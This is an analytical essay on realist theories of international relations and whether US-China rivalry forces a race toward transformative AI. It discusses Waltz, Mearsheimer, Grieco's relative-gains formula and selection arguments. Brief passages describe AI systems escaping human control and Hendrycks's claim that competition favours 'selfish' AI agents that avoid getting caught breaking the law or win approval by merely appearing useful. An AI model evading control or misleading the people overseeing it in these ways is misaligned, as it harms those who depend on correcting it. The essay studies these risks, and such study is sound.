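# Realism in international relations and the governance of transformative AI

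## What the question asks and the theories it draws on

Realism is a family of theories about international politics. Realists start from the fact that no authority stands above states to protect them or enforce their promises. Each state must therefore see to its own security, so realists expect states to compete for power. Scholars built these theories to explain wars, alliances and arms races. In debates about artificial intelligence, most people encounter realism as the claim that "if we slow down, China will not."

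In September 2026, leading American politicians answered a call for restraint with versions of that sentence. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, had asked developers to slow their progress, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had backed him. Two days later, President Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said the country could not have a moratorium without losing its competitive edge to China. Qi (2026) reported his remark in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times.

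The argument has four steps. First, Chinese developers would continue at much the same speed whatever American developers did. Second, they would then catch up and take the lead. Third, the lead is worth more than any safety gained from the delay. Fourth, nobody can hold both countries to a joint slowdown. This is an argument about structure, meaning the absence of an authority above states and the way capabilities are spread among them. It does not rely on Xi Jinping's character, the ideology of the Communist Party or the wishes of American voters, so it would be the same with different people in every office.

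A claim about structure still depends on facts, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes the second step. It estimates that Chinese developers are about six to seven months behind American ones, and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if they could not stay close by training on American models' outputs or reusing methods that American companies have already proved. If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy, so on this estimate the United States would lose less of its lead than most people assume. If that is right, the structural reasoning still holds but leads to a different policy.

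Senior Chinese figures have also refused to slow down. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount", according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. His reported reason was that regulators should not hold back progress over any single worry, rather than that a rival might get ahead. A refusal to slow down therefore does not by itself prove that a government is acting out of rivalry.

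### What is at stake

Transformative AI means AI whose effects on the economy and on power would be at least comparable to those of the Industrial Revolution, whatever the system's design. AI could meet this definition without being superintelligent, which means far more capable than humans in almost every cognitive task. Effects on that scale would change how much each state can do relative to the others. Realists call this the distribution of capabilities and base their reasoning on it. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) reports the view that governments feel pressure from AI less because it is new than because they expect it to become a source of power.

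Four outcomes are in dispute, and an answer about one need not carry over to the rest:

- how fast developers build such systems;
- who controls them, whether companies, civilian agencies or armed forces, and in how many countries;
- what safety rules each government imposes at home;
- what limits governments agree on with each other.

Rivalry might push a government to develop AI faster, for example, and still leave it free to choose between private laboratories and a state programme. Rivalry also does not prevent all international rule-making. Tallberg and colleagues cite a Council of Europe inventory in which international organisations launched 166 AI governance initiatives between 2015 and 2021, and national authorities launched 154. International efforts in those years included non-binding texts, such as the OECD's principles, so the count is weak evidence that rivals will accept limits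 that disadvantage them.

### Anarchy and the three levels of explanation

In this literature, anarchy means the absence of any authority above states that can enforce rules on them, not disorder. Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, grants in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000) that states obey most international law most of the time. But strong states bend or break it when they choose, and no police force punishes them. Waltz founded structural realism, the theory that structure explains the main patterns of world politics more than leaders or regimes do. He focuses mostly on the great powers, the few states with so much economic and military capability that all the others have to plan around them. The United States and China are the great powers that matter most for AI.

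Waltz's *Man, the State, and War* (1959) sorted explanations of war into three levels: the individual, the state and the system of states. The same levels can be used to explain other events, such as Trump's refusal to slow AI development. Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump sees AI leadership as a contest with China, that he and his allies dismiss the safety worries as overblown or self-serving, and that Congress is divided and has done little. An individual-level explanation would rest on Trump's own convictions and imply that a different president would choose a different policy. A state-level explanation would rest on a deadlocked Congress or the influence of technology companies. A system-level explanation would rest on a capable rival that nobody can bind, and imply that a new president and a new Congress would adopt much the same policy.

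The levels are compatible. In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, Waltz says that the effects of structure must be added to explanations from inside states rather than replace them. The dispute is over how much each level contributes, and it is hard to settle because factors at all three levels may favor the same outcome, as they seem to have done in Washington in September 2026.

### Three schools

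Realists treat the distribution of power among states as the main cause of international outcomes. Older realists traced the struggle for power to human nature, while structural realists trace it to anarchy. Structural realists disagree about how much power a state should want. Offensive realists expect great powers to take as much as they can get, while defensive realists expect them to seek enough for security and sometimes to gain from restraint. Lin-Greenberg tells students in *Emerging Technology + International Security*, a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that realists care about a technology to the extent that it shifts power. He also gives the common criticism that realists treat states like billiard balls and ignore what goes on inside them.

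Liberal theorists of international relations look at individuals and their rights, markets, elected governments, and the treaties and organisations through which governments deal with one another. They expect trade and institutions to make cooperation worthwhile even under anarchy. In AI, they can point to companies that operate across many jurisdictions, and to every government's interest in common rules if the alternative is a contest to regulate least. Waltz replies that powerful states create institutions and maintain them for as long as they serve those states' interests. He also argues that even a world of democracies would remain anarchic, and that no state in it could be sure that its friends would remain friendly.

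Constructivists hold that shared ideas and identities determine what anarchy leads states to do. In *Anarchy is what states make of it* (1992), Wendt describes the debate between realists and liberals as one over "structure" and "process", where process means how states interact and learn. He argues that competition for power results from process. A constructivist would therefore ask how American and Chinese officials came to see each other's AI programmes as a threat before asking what the threat compels them to do.

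All three schools leave room for human decisions somewhere, so they differ from strict technological determinism, the idea that technology is an independent force with effects of its own. Someone can believe that the technology itself makes AI inevitable without believing that the structure of the international system makes it too risky for either government to stop, or believe the second without the first.

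### Three ways in which structure might decide

People who say that rivalry will settle the future of AI may mean any of three things. Under strict determination, structure leaves only one possible outcome, whoever decides. Under long-run determination, states can deviate for a time, but competition corrects or removes those that do. Under constraint, structure makes some choices less attractive but leaves several open.

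Read literally, Johnson's remark about the competitive edge is a claim of constraint, since he only identified a disadvantage of a moratorium. Deciding that the disadvantage is too great is a further judgement, which he and his colleagues are free to make differently. In political argument, people move very quickly from "this would put us at a disadvantage" to "we have no choice".

Comparing India and Japan helps to separate the three meanings. Both countries are near China, which has had nuclear weapons since 1964, and both have long-standing territorial disputes with it. Both have had the scientists and industry to build a bomb, but only India has built one.

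If Japan and India really are in the same position, strict determination is false, because one pair of states that act differently in the same position is enough to refute it. A realist will reply that their positions differ, because the United States has promised to defend Japan, with nuclear weapons if necessary, and has made India no such promise. The reply is fair, since according to Waltz, Japanese officials had indicated that Japan would acquire a nuclear force if it came to doubt the American guarantee. But it also weakens the strict claim. If an alliance can substitute for a bomb, Japan had at least two ways to be safe, and structure did not determine which one it chose.

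Long-run determination is harder to test. In 2000, Waltz called a country's choice not to become a great power a "structural anomaly" that would be difficult to sustain, and he expected Japan's inhibitions about nuclear weapons to fade with memories of the Second World War. More than a quarter of a century later, Japan still has no nuclear weapons. This counts somewhat against him, but he gave no date, so the prediction could still come true. He admits that his theory is better at predicting what will happen than when. The theory would gain support if states abstained and then reversed course under pressure, or kept abstaining and lost wars, allies or standing. Long abstention without serious harm would count against it. Anyone who applies the idea to AI needs to explain how soon a state that slowed down would suffer, and by what mechanism, because otherwise no event could count against the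 claim.

Constraint fits the case best. Japan abstains from nuclear weapons, but it relies on an ally and keeps the means to build them, as one would expect of a government that feels the pressure to arm and has found another way to manage it. Average behavior across many countries can also be evidence for constraint, even if there are many exceptions. Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that competition among states makes leaders more willing to adopt policies that speed the uptake of new technology, because they fear attack or coercion if they fall behind. The evidence would count against constraint if secure states hurried as much as threatened ones, and if governments abstained without suffering for it or taking any precautions.

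Waltz took this position too. He wrote that structures "shape and shove" but do not determine what states do. He had expected NATO to dwindle after the Cold War, and when it expanded instead, he said he had underestimated "America's folly". He reasoned that a state stronger than all others can ignore structural pressure for a while with little to fear. This explanation may be too convenient, since it lets the theory survive a failed prediction. But if strength lets a state resist structural pressure, a government's freedom to slow down AI development should depend on how far ahead it is, and the size of the American lead should matter more than the existence of a rivalry.

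Lecture notes on Waltz from MIT OpenCourseWare include two ways to criticize such arguments. A critic can ask whether the conclusions follow from the premises, or whether the premises hold in all periods or only in some. The purpose of both is to find out whether more is possible than the theory suggests.

### Five years or fifty

Much of the disagreement comes from people looking at different stretches of time. Lin-Greenberg teaches the example of the machine gun. Armies used early models in colonial wars, but elites attached to the ideal of the gentleman soldier kept resisting the weapon, and armies accepted it only slowly even in the First World War. Someone who studied a few years of the late nineteenth century would have found that culture and class determined how readily armies adopted it, but comparing 1870 with 1920 would have shown that the resistance made little difference in the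 end.

Waltz worked on the longer timescale. Ruggie, in *Continuity and Transformation in the World Polity* (1983), quotes him as holding that a "similarity of outcomes prevails" even though states, alliances and weapons change. That can be true even if every particular decision along the way is open, so a choice may be open over five years but not over fifty.

For most technologies, the long run matters more than the short run because late adopters can catch up. Transformative AI may be different. If the decisive advances come within a few years and mistakes made then are hard to reverse, a pause could achieve everything its supporters wanted even if competition would have ended it after a decade. But a short pause might also give a rival a lead that others could never close. Evidence that competition wins in the long run is not enough to determine which of these would happen.

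The number of states under study makes a similar difference. Japan could forgo nuclear weapons, but doing so did not stop other countries from acquiring them. Similarly, the United States or China may be able to slow its own AI industry, but neither can ensure on its own that nobody builds transformative AI.

### Agents and structures

Alexander Wendt objected to the view, described so far, that structure is something outside states that constrains them. In *The agent-structure problem in international relations theory*, Wendt (1987) criticized two rival schools for their answers to the agent-structure problem, the question of how actors relate to the structures they act in. Structural realists take states as given and treat structure as a limit on their choices. World-system theorists, who start from the capitalist world economy, treat structure as what produces states. Wendt argued that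 both miss half of the relation. Drawing on structuration theory in sociology, he held that structures exist only through what agents do, but also limit what agents can do and help to make them the agents they are.

The AI rivalry is somewhat like this. Each official who says that the other side will never slow down gives that side a reason to keep going. Even a call for restraint can intensify the rivalry. Qi cites Chinese experts who saw both Amodei's appeal and the politicians' rejection of it as attempts to contain China.

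A structure that exists only because people maintain it can still be hard to change. Drivers keep to the left only because other drivers do, but one who switches sides alone will probably crash. Sweden was able to switch in 1967 because its government could set a date and bind everyone to it. The United States and China have no government above them to do that, so they would have to arrange the change themselves while each doubted that the other would follow through.

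## The structural realist case that rivals must race

People who doubt that Washington and Beijing could arrange a joint slowdown often rely, knowingly or not, on structural realism. Kenneth Waltz set out the theory in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), and John Mearsheimer gave it a harsher form in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). Neither book is about AI, but later writers combined this reasoning with claims about the technology and concluded that the United States and China will race, or that they ought to. In a race, rivals speed up AI development and accept less safety because each fears the other will get there first.

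### Waltz's definition of structure

Waltz wanted to know why wars keep happening even though their immediate causes differ. He notes that many historians blame the First World War on two closely balanced coalitions, while many blame the Second on states that failed to combine against an alliance that had upset the balance. Each explanation may be right about its own war, but neither explains why wars recur. Waltz looked for that explanation in the conditions that states faced in both periods.

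He defined those conditions by the system's ordering principle, the character of its units and the distribution of capabilities among them. The ordering principle is how the parts of the system relate to one another. Inside a country it is hierarchy, because courts and ministries can give orders that others must obey, and among states it is anarchy. The units are states, which Waltz called "like units" because each of them taxes, makes laws and arranges its own defence, however well or badly. He counted population, territory, natural resources, economic and military strength, and political stability and competence as capabilities. Anarchy has lasted for centuries and states still do much the same jobs, so in practice only the distribution of capabilities changes much. In this theory, AI would affect that distribution by altering economic and military strength.

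Waltz's main prediction is that power tends to balance. Every state wants at least to survive, and none can count on others to save it, so when one state grows very strong, the others try to offset its strength by building up their own forces and economies or by forming alliances. When there are only two great powers, each must rely mainly on itself because its allies are too weak to make much difference. Waltz points out that France left NATO's command structure and China broke with the Soviet bloc during the Cold War, and neither defection tilted the balance between the superpowers.

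If only the United States and China can build the most advanced AI, the same reasoning implies that neither can rely on allies to make up for a slow AI industry of its own. The comparison is imperfect, since American developers depend on chips that a Taiwanese company makes with Dutch machines. Waltz also thought that two rivals with only each other to watch are less likely to miscalculate, and so less likely to fight, than several rivals with shifting alliances.

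### Mearsheimer's five assumptions

Waltz assumed little about what states want beyond survival. Mearsheimer tried to show that even this modest aim leads great powers to seek as much power as they can get. The Wilson Center's *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics*, an account of a talk he gave on his book, lists his starting points:

- states are the main actors in a system with no higher authority;
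- every state has some capacity to attack others;
- no state can be certain of another's long-term intentions;
- survival is each state's highest goal;
- states calculate rationally how to achieve their goals.

Together, these assumptions give states reason to fear one another, though none of them alone makes a state aggressive. A neighbour that can attack, and whose intentions nobody can verify, is dangerous even if it means no harm. A state in trouble has no higher authority to call for help, so it has to protect itself. Because the strongest state is the hardest to attack, a rational state that cares most about survival will look for chances to gain power at its rivals' expense. Mearsheimer concludes that it will stop only when it has become a hegemon, the one great power in its region.

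Mearsheimer thinks no state can dominate the whole world, because armies cannot easily cross oceans to conquer another great power. He allows one unlikely exception, a state with such clear nuclear superiority that it could devastate its rivals without fear of retaliation. Some people expect superintelligence to give its first owner a comparable advantage. Anyone who accepts both this prediction and his theory should expect great powers to want superintelligence more than almost anything else.

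Slenzok argues in *What Is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism* that the assumptions about uncertainty, survival and rationality, as Mearsheimer states them, do not imply that states will relentlessly seek hegemony. Napoleonic France and Nazi Germany both sought hegemony, and both regimes fell within a few years of their greatest conquests. A state that put survival first might therefore reasonably decide that it was already strong enough.

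Mearsheimer answers that great powers weigh costs and risks before they act, and wait when a bid would fail. This amendment is sensible, but it means we cannot use his theory to predict whether a state will seize a particular opportunity until we know how the state rates its chances, which we cannot infer from anarchy.

### Relative gains

Even states that could profit from an agreement may turn it down. Joseph Grieco, an American political scientist, explained why in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988). Under anarchy, he argued, a government asks who will gain more from a deal as well as whether it will gain, because today's partner may use the larger share against it later. He wrote the idea as a formula:

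U = V − k(W − V)

U is the value a state places on the deal, V is its own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k, which is always positive, is how much the state minds a gap between the two gains.

Suppose that an AI safety treaty would be worth 4 to the United States and 6 to China, in arbitrary units, so that the gap between their gains is 2. If k is 1, the United States values the treaty at 4 − 1 × 2 = 2 and signs. If k is 3, it values the treaty at 4 − 3 × 2 = −2 and refuses, even though signing would make it better off than before. The treaty fails whenever k is greater than 2.

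Grieco expected k to be higher between old adversaries than between allies, in security than in trade, and where a gain in one field easily converts into strength in another. The American and Chinese governments have reason to think all three conditions hold for AI. Chinese officials would have grounds to object to a cap on AI development at today's level, because it would preserve the American lead. A cap that first let Chinese developers catch up would end that lead.

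Concern about relative gains makes agreement harder but not impossible. Grieco noted that states can use side payments to even out the gains, and access to advanced AI chips could serve as one. In 1991, the political scientist Robert Powell argued that relative gains matter when a state could use them to attack its partner with acceptable losses. Because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, either would risk extreme losses by attacking the other, which should keep their sensitivity to relative gains low. If officials came to believe that AI could disable a rival's nuclear forces, that sensitivity should rise steeply.

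### The argument applied to AI

The argument that a race is unavoidable combines structural realism with four premises: AI is a source of power, states cannot know one another's intentions, no one can enforce their promises, and a state that falls behind may never catch up. On this view, each great power must race and refuse binding limits.

The argument that rivals must race requires a lead in AI to give a state power over those behind it, in addition to the benefits that everyone eventually gets. Few people dispute that AI is a source of power. A government with systems that could do the work of engineers, intelligence analysts and hackers could both expand its economy and improve its weapons. People disagree about how much being first is worth. Electricity transformed every industrial economy, but the countries that adopted it a few years late did not become subjects of the early adopters.

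A rival's intentions are harder to know with AI than with many weapons. Most people would agree on what a missile silo in a satellite photograph is for, but a photograph of a data centre does not show whether the computers inside are training a system to design medicines or to attack power grids. The same system might do both. Even an honest government cannot promise much on behalf of its successors, who will inherit whatever it builds.

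Detecting cheating on a treaty and responding to it are separate problems. Arms control between great powers has never depended on an outside enforcer. A government can safely sign a treaty if it would detect cheating early enough to resume its own programme before the cheat gained an important advantage. The lack of an enforcer therefore prevents a treaty from working only if a cheat could gain such an advantage very quickly.

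The case therefore depends mostly on the premise that a lag may be permanent. People who accept this premise usually reason that AI systems will take over the work of AI research, so the leading country's systems will improve faster than its rival's until a gap of months becomes one that no effort can close. The winner's advantage, meaning how much better off the first state to build superintelligence would be than its rival, would then be enormous. If followers can keep copying leaders, as Chinese developers have done according to ChinaTalk, the gap stays small and the winner's advantage is smaller too. Past copying is imperfect evidence, though, because a leader that saw decisive power within reach could stop releasing its systems to the public.

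Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion needs a fifth, that losing the race is more dangerous than running it. Racing could end in loss of control, where no human or state can correct what an advanced AI system does. A state that fell victim to its own system would not have gained security. Mearsheimer's assumption that states put survival first can therefore support restraint as well as racing, since a government that thought loss of control likely would have a realist reason to hold back. Those who say that states must race are judging this technical risk, which structural realism offers no way to assess.

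The argument also conflates racing to develop AI with refusing binding limits on it. A state could develop AI as fast as possible and still accept a binding limit on some uses, such as a ban on letting AI systems launch nuclear weapons. The premises count most strongly against limits on the overall pace of development, because those limits would affect who leads.

### Who makes the argument, and how strongly

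Maurizio Tinnirello applied Mearsheimer's theory to AI in *Offensive Realism and the Insecure Structure of the International System* (2019), a chapter in a book on AI safety. He argued that insecurity leads great powers to pursue AI for hegemony and hinders its safe development. If so, technical safety research cannot be enough, because a threatened government will have reason to use a system before the researchers have finished. Of the writers discussed here, he comes closest to concluding that an unsafe race is inevitable, though only while the international system keeps its present structure.

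Leopold Aschenbrenner reached a wider audience with *Situational Awareness* (2024), a long essay he published after leaving OpenAI. He expected AI systems to automate AI research within a few years and produce superintelligence soon afterwards. He compared a lead of even a couple of years to the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991, and thought superintelligence might make a rival's nuclear deterrent useless. He had little hope for a safety treaty in the early period. He argued that by the time both governments took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it, they would also understand its value, and each would be too tempted to break out of the agreement.

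Aschenbrenner comes close to claiming that treaties will inevitably fail, at least while the race is tight, but he does not treat the result of the race as inevitable. He warned that the United States might lose because its AI companies guarded their secrets badly. He wanted a comfortable lead partly so that American developers could slow down at the most dangerous moment, and he thought a clear lead would let the United States offer China a deal. He also wanted democracies to win because he feared what a dictatorship would do with superintelligence. Waltz and Mearsheimer leave out this consideration, and a strict structural realist would expect the United States to race against a democratic China too.

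In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as a system that surpasses the sharpest human minds at every task, which is close to what others call superintelligence. It proposed multiyear government contracts for leading AI and data centre companies, and the highest defence priority rating for the supplies they would need. The commissioners did not claim that the structure of the international system left Congress no choice. They were trying to persuade Congress to fund a programme, which would have been unnecessary if rivalry were bound to produce one anyway. Their recommendation is evidence that some people in Washington felt pressure to race, though it does little to show that the pressure was irresistible.

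Dan Hendrycks, a safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, accepted much of the same picture in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expected national power to depend increasingly on AI and on access to AI chips, and urged the United States to make more of its own chips because so many come from Taiwan. But they opposed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. They argued that China would be able to see such a project and would not wait to be dominated. It might sabotage the project, and fear of sabotage could deter both sides from trying.

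Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang agreed with Aschenbrenner that superintelligence could be decisive and that rivals could not trust each other, but they recommended a quite different policy. They disagreed with him about what a rival would do when it saw itself losing. Structural realists can argue for either prediction, so all-out racing does not follow from the theory alone.

### What Waltz said his theory could predict

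Waltz would probably have objected to the word "must". He had already used the phrase "shape and shove" in a 1986 reply to critics. In that reply, according to Bradshaw's *Have Waltz's Critics Misunderstood His Theory of International Politics?*, he wrote that structures "do not determine behaviours and outcomes". This concedes more than his wording in 2000, because it covers outcomes as well as policies. Someone who accepts that each government is free to choose therefore cannot cite the 1986 wording to claim that the race will happen anyway.

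Colin Elman asked whether theories like Waltz's could also explain foreign policy, and Waltz (1996) answered in *International Politics Is Not Foreign Policy* that his could not. His theory is about why states in similar positions behave similarly despite their domestic differences. Explaining why such states behave differently, he argued, requires a theory of how governments work. A theory of international politics can account for a state's behaviour only when outside pressure outweighs the state's internal disposition, which he said "seldom happens".

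Waltz explained the point by comparing two kinds of market. A farmer in a perfectly competitive market has to accept the going price and keep costs down or go out of business, so an economist can predict what the farmer will do without knowing anything about the farm. Where a few large firms share a market, economists can't predict a firm's behaviour this way, because each firm is under pressure from the others but can also manipulate the market and manoeuvre among its competitors. They can say useful things about such firms, "but nothing for sure". He based his theory on the second kind of market.

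This comparison poses a problem for the claim that the United States and China must race. Two dominant firms may fight a price war that ruins them both, or each may keep prices high because it knows the other would match a cut. The number of firms does not determine which happens. The United States and China are likewise each large enough to affect what the other does, so if one decided to slow down, the other would face a different choice. A small state outside the race has much less influence and is more like the farmer.

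One can still argue that AI is among the rare cases in which outside pressure dominates. If officials in both capitals believed that a rival was months from decisive superiority, their other concerns might matter very little. That argument applies only to a particular moment, and its supporters would need evidence of what the officials believed and how long they thought they had. Before then, a large country with nuclear weapons and an ocean between itself and its rival has more room to choose than most countries.

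In *Reckless States and Realism*, Mearsheimer (2009) argues that Waltz went wrong by declining to assume that states are rational. Without that assumption, Waltz's theory cannot explain what states do, and Mearsheimer is unconvinced that it can still explain international outcomes, because those depend heavily on what states do. The criticism seems right. A prediction that the United States will race is a prediction about foreign policy, so the AI argument needs Mearsheimer's version of the theory, in which states are rational. Those who make the argument must then work out what a rational state would do about a technology that might escape its control.

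### Whether anything could count against the theory

Mearsheimer grants that states sometimes ignore his advice. A great power may pass up a chance to gain power because of ideology, domestic politics or a simple mistake. He calls such behavior foolish and says it has bad consequences for the state. This reply fits many possible outcomes in AI. If both countries race, they behave as he expects. If one holds back and suffers, it bears the consequences he predicts. If it holds back and prospers, a defender can say that the consequences will come later.

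Waltz gave himself a similar way to avoid being proved wrong about NATO. He admitted underestimating American folly but maintained that his forecast had "in a basic sense" come true, since NATO no longer had an enemy to guard its members against. He attributed its expansion partly to President Clinton's need for votes in cities with large East European communities and to the arms industry's interest in new customers. These may be good explanations of the expansion, but a critic could fairly ask what NATO would have had to do to disprove his forecast.

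Vasquez (1997), in *The Realist Paradigm and Degenerative versus Progressive Research Programs*, turned this suspicion into a general charge. He borrowed a test from Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science who held that scientists may reasonably revise a theory in trouble if the revisions lead to new predictions and some of those come true. A research programme degenerates if its revisions only explain away failures. Vasquez examined research on Waltz's claim that states balance against power, and argued that the growing number of amendments was a sign of degeneration. Stephen Walt, for instance, had proposed that states balance against threats rather than power. Other realists found that states often leave the balancing to someone else, or join the stronger side for profit. If realists can count all of these behaviours as support for realism, it is hard to imagine what a state could do to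 refute it.

Waltz had already answered part of this in 1996, when he said that the charge of a "regressive" shift did not trouble him because he was trying to develop a theory rather than conform to Lakatos's ideas. He said a theory should be judged by how much it explains. He also disowned the amendments, arguing that adding threats or motives to the theory brings in facts about particular states and so produces a different theory. Other realists replied to Vasquez that he had mistaken ordinary disagreement for decay, since realists who contradict one another are not defending a single claim together.

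The point about disagreement is a good one, since Walt and Waltz can both be realists without either being responsible for the other's predictions. Waltz's dismissal of Lakatos is less satisfying, because a theory that can explain every result after the event has not explained much. His best defence is that he predicted only that balances would tend to form, not when they would form or which states would form them. This protects his theory from most counterexamples, but it also makes the theory almost useless for predicting whether two particular governments will race to build AI in the next few years. Predicting that requires Mearsheimer's bolder theory, which carries a greater risk of being wrong.

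A version of the AI argument that could be proved wrong would name in advance something that great powers will not do. Mearsheimer can already explain a treaty that records the existing balance of power, since neither side gives anything up by signing it. He would have much more trouble explaining an agreement that held back a power's most advanced AI work, made it lose ground to its rival, and lasted for years in which it could have cheated without being caught in time. Defenders of the theory should say, before anyone signs such an agreement, that the theory will have failed if the United States and China keep the agreement and neither becomes weaker or less secure as a result.

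## The claim that competition selects technologies and rules

Mearsheimer's theory works only if states calculate rationally, but another argument for determinism doesn't need this assumption. Governments might adopt or refuse a powerful technology for all sorts of reasons, many of them foolish. But if those that refuse it keep losing ground to those that adopt it, most of the governments that survive will be adopters, whatever anyone intended. Waltz used a version of this idea when he argued that competition and socialisation make states behave alike. The argument is about the long-run outcome, so a great deal depends on how long selection takes.

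### How competition selects

When the political scientist Allan Dafoe wrote *On Technological Determinism* (2015), scholars mostly used the term "technological determinism" to dismiss other people's claims. Dafoe wanted to know when the idea might be true. He proposed a mechanism he called "military-economic adaptationism", in which military and economic competition confines societies to certain paths of technical and social development.

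In this mechanism, societies start out with different weapons, industries and laws. As they compete, some combinations help them win more battles or raise more revenue than others do. The losing societies then copy the winners or disappear.

European history has examples of both outcomes. In eighteenth-century Poland, a single deputy could veto any act of parliament, and the country never raised enough tax to fund an army that matched its neighbours'. By 1795, Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided up all its territory. Prussia lost disastrously to Napoleon in 1806, and its reformers decided that to build an army like France's, they needed a society more like France's. They abolished serfdom, opened the officer corps to commoners and later introduced conscription. This is why the claim covers rules as well as technologies. Copying does not always work. Poland abolished the veto in 1791,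 but Russia invaded the next year.

The military historian Trevor Dupuy, in a passage posted by the Dupuy Institute, argued that, except for strategic nuclear weapons, no new weapon had changed the balance of power until an army built it into new tactics. If AI follows the usual pattern, a government could own the best models and gain little until its armed forces learned to use them. A slower rival would then have time to catch up, which it might not have if AI resembles nuclear weapons.

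Dafoe did not think this made constructivist historians wrong. As with the machine gun, culture and accident can explain what one group does over a few years, while competition explains what whole societies end up with. Both accounts can be true because competition removes bad choices only after people have made them. Competition might ensure that somebody builds transformative AI this century without determining which company builds it, in which year, or under what safety rules.

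Competition also has to be intense. Japan's Tokugawa rulers restricted gun-making in the seventeenth century, and Japanese firearms changed little for about two hundred years. This was safe because the rulers had ended the civil wars at home and no foreign power seriously threatened them. American warships arrived in 1853 to demand trade. By 1868 the Tokugawa government had fallen, and its successors were buying modern weapons as fast as they could. A determinist can fairly cite this case, since Japan eventually had to rearm. But the delay lasted two centuries, which is longer than anyone who wants to delay AI until it is safe would need.

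Dafoe treated his theory as a special case of a broader one, "sociotechnical selectionism", in which forces other than war and trade can drive selection. Where competition is weak, beliefs or professional habits may determine which technologies spread, and constructivist explanations apply.

### Companies and AI systems

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks (2023) extends the same reasoning to companies and to AI systems themselves. He starts from three conditions for selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin identified: members of a population must differ, later members must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. None of these conditions requires genes. AI systems differ in their goals and abilities, developers build new ones from old ones, and customers adopt some more widely than others, so Hendrycks concludes that selection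 will act on them.

He expects it to favour selfish systems, by which he means systems whose behaviour helps them spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend it. In one of his examples, a company tells its AI agent not to get caught breaking the law, while a rival tells its agent not to break the law. The first agent has more options, so it will usually earn more, and other companies will copy it.

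One objection is that people choose which AI systems spread. Farmers bred cattle for docility, and customers could likewise choose AI systems that stay under control. Hendrycks's reply, which seems to me the crux of the disagreement, is that a system can spread merely by appearing useful, and that people who know less than the system will reward answers that sound right.

He also argues that competition has already eroded safety. Engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Developers later moved to deep learning, which performs far better but produces systems whose abilities they cannot fully explain or predict. This history fits his argument but is weaker evidence than it looks, because hardly anyone feared a chess program, so developers had little reason to value the transparency they gave up.

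Hendrycks cites the Price equation, a general formula for how the average of a trait changes in a population:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Let z be the share of its research budget that an AI company spends on safety, and w the factor by which the company grows in a year. A bar over a letter means an average. The first term on the right measures selection, and it is negative if companies that spend more on safety grow more slowly. The second term measures how much companies change their own spending.

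Suppose an industry has two companies of equal size. The careful one spends 20% on safety and grows by 10% a year, while the careless one spends 10% and grows by 20%. After a year, the industry's average safety spending, weighted by company size, has fallen from 15% to about 14.8%, because the careless company now makes up more of the industry. At these rates, its share will reach 61% after five years and 85% after twenty. But if a law made both companies raise their safety spending by one percentage point in the first year, without changing their growth, the average would rise to about 15.8%.

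In this example the law has a larger effect in one year than selection, although selection would eventually undo the gain if nobody raised the requirement again. The numbers are invented, and a larger difference in growth would increase the effect of selection. Hendrycks also allows for the second term. He writes that global coordination could prevent the competitive struggle and thwart selection, though he thinks such coordination would have to be unprecedented.

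### Two nuclear-armed states and a few years

For competition to determine what states do, several things have to be true:

- contests are frequent enough that better practices win more often than lucky ones;
- losing eliminates the loser or makes it change;
- practices persist, or pass to successors and imitators, for long enough that competition can reward or punish them;
- there is time for several rounds.

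The United States and China compete in trade, but their armies have not fought each other since the Korean War ended in 1953. Each could destroy much of the other with nuclear weapons, so neither can conquer the other as Poland's neighbours conquered Poland. Waltz himself noted in 1979 that states rarely die, and said he would bet on them outliving large companies, perhaps even on Uganda outliving Ford or IBM.

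His list of durable states also included the Soviet Union, which broke up twelve years later. The breakup is probably the best modern evidence for selection. The Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons and nobody invaded it, but its economy fell behind that of the United States during a rivalry of more than forty years. If economic competition helped to destroy it, nuclear weapons do not protect a state from every kind of elimination. Historians disagree about how much competition contributed, compared with nationalism in the republics and Mikhail Gorbachev's decisions.

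Government policies on AI do not last long enough for slow selection to work on them. President Biden's main executive order on AI lasted from October 2023 until January 2025, when Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. That was too little time to see from the results of competition whether the order helped or harmed the country.

Two states are also a very small population. In biology, chance can outweigh selection in small populations because a few accidents may remove the better-adapted members. If the United States or China built superintelligence first, the reason might be a single research discovery or a stolen file rather than a general policy of speed. If the first superintelligence gave its owner permanent control, or escaped everyone's control, the competition would not be repeated. Evolution also requires survivors who carry on the successful practice, so it could not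 continue after a catastrophe that removed both states.

This should not reassure anyone worried about a race, because competition does not weed out risky behaviour until disaster happens. Before 2008, banks that lent recklessly often grew faster than cautious ones. Charles Prince, who ran Citigroup, said in 2007 that while the music was playing, you had to get up and dance. When the crisis came, governments rescued many of the reckless banks, and the banking system survived and could be reformed. A careless AI programme might likewise beat its rivals until it caused a serious accident, but that accident might leave no chance for reform.

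People who apply the selection argument to the next few years usually expect leaders to foresee that falling behind would be fatal and to speed up before it happens. This prediction may be correct, but it relies on foresight, so it loses the selection argument's main attraction, which was that nobody had to plan. A government can also be wrong about which policies will cause it to fall behind.

### Roads that societies did take

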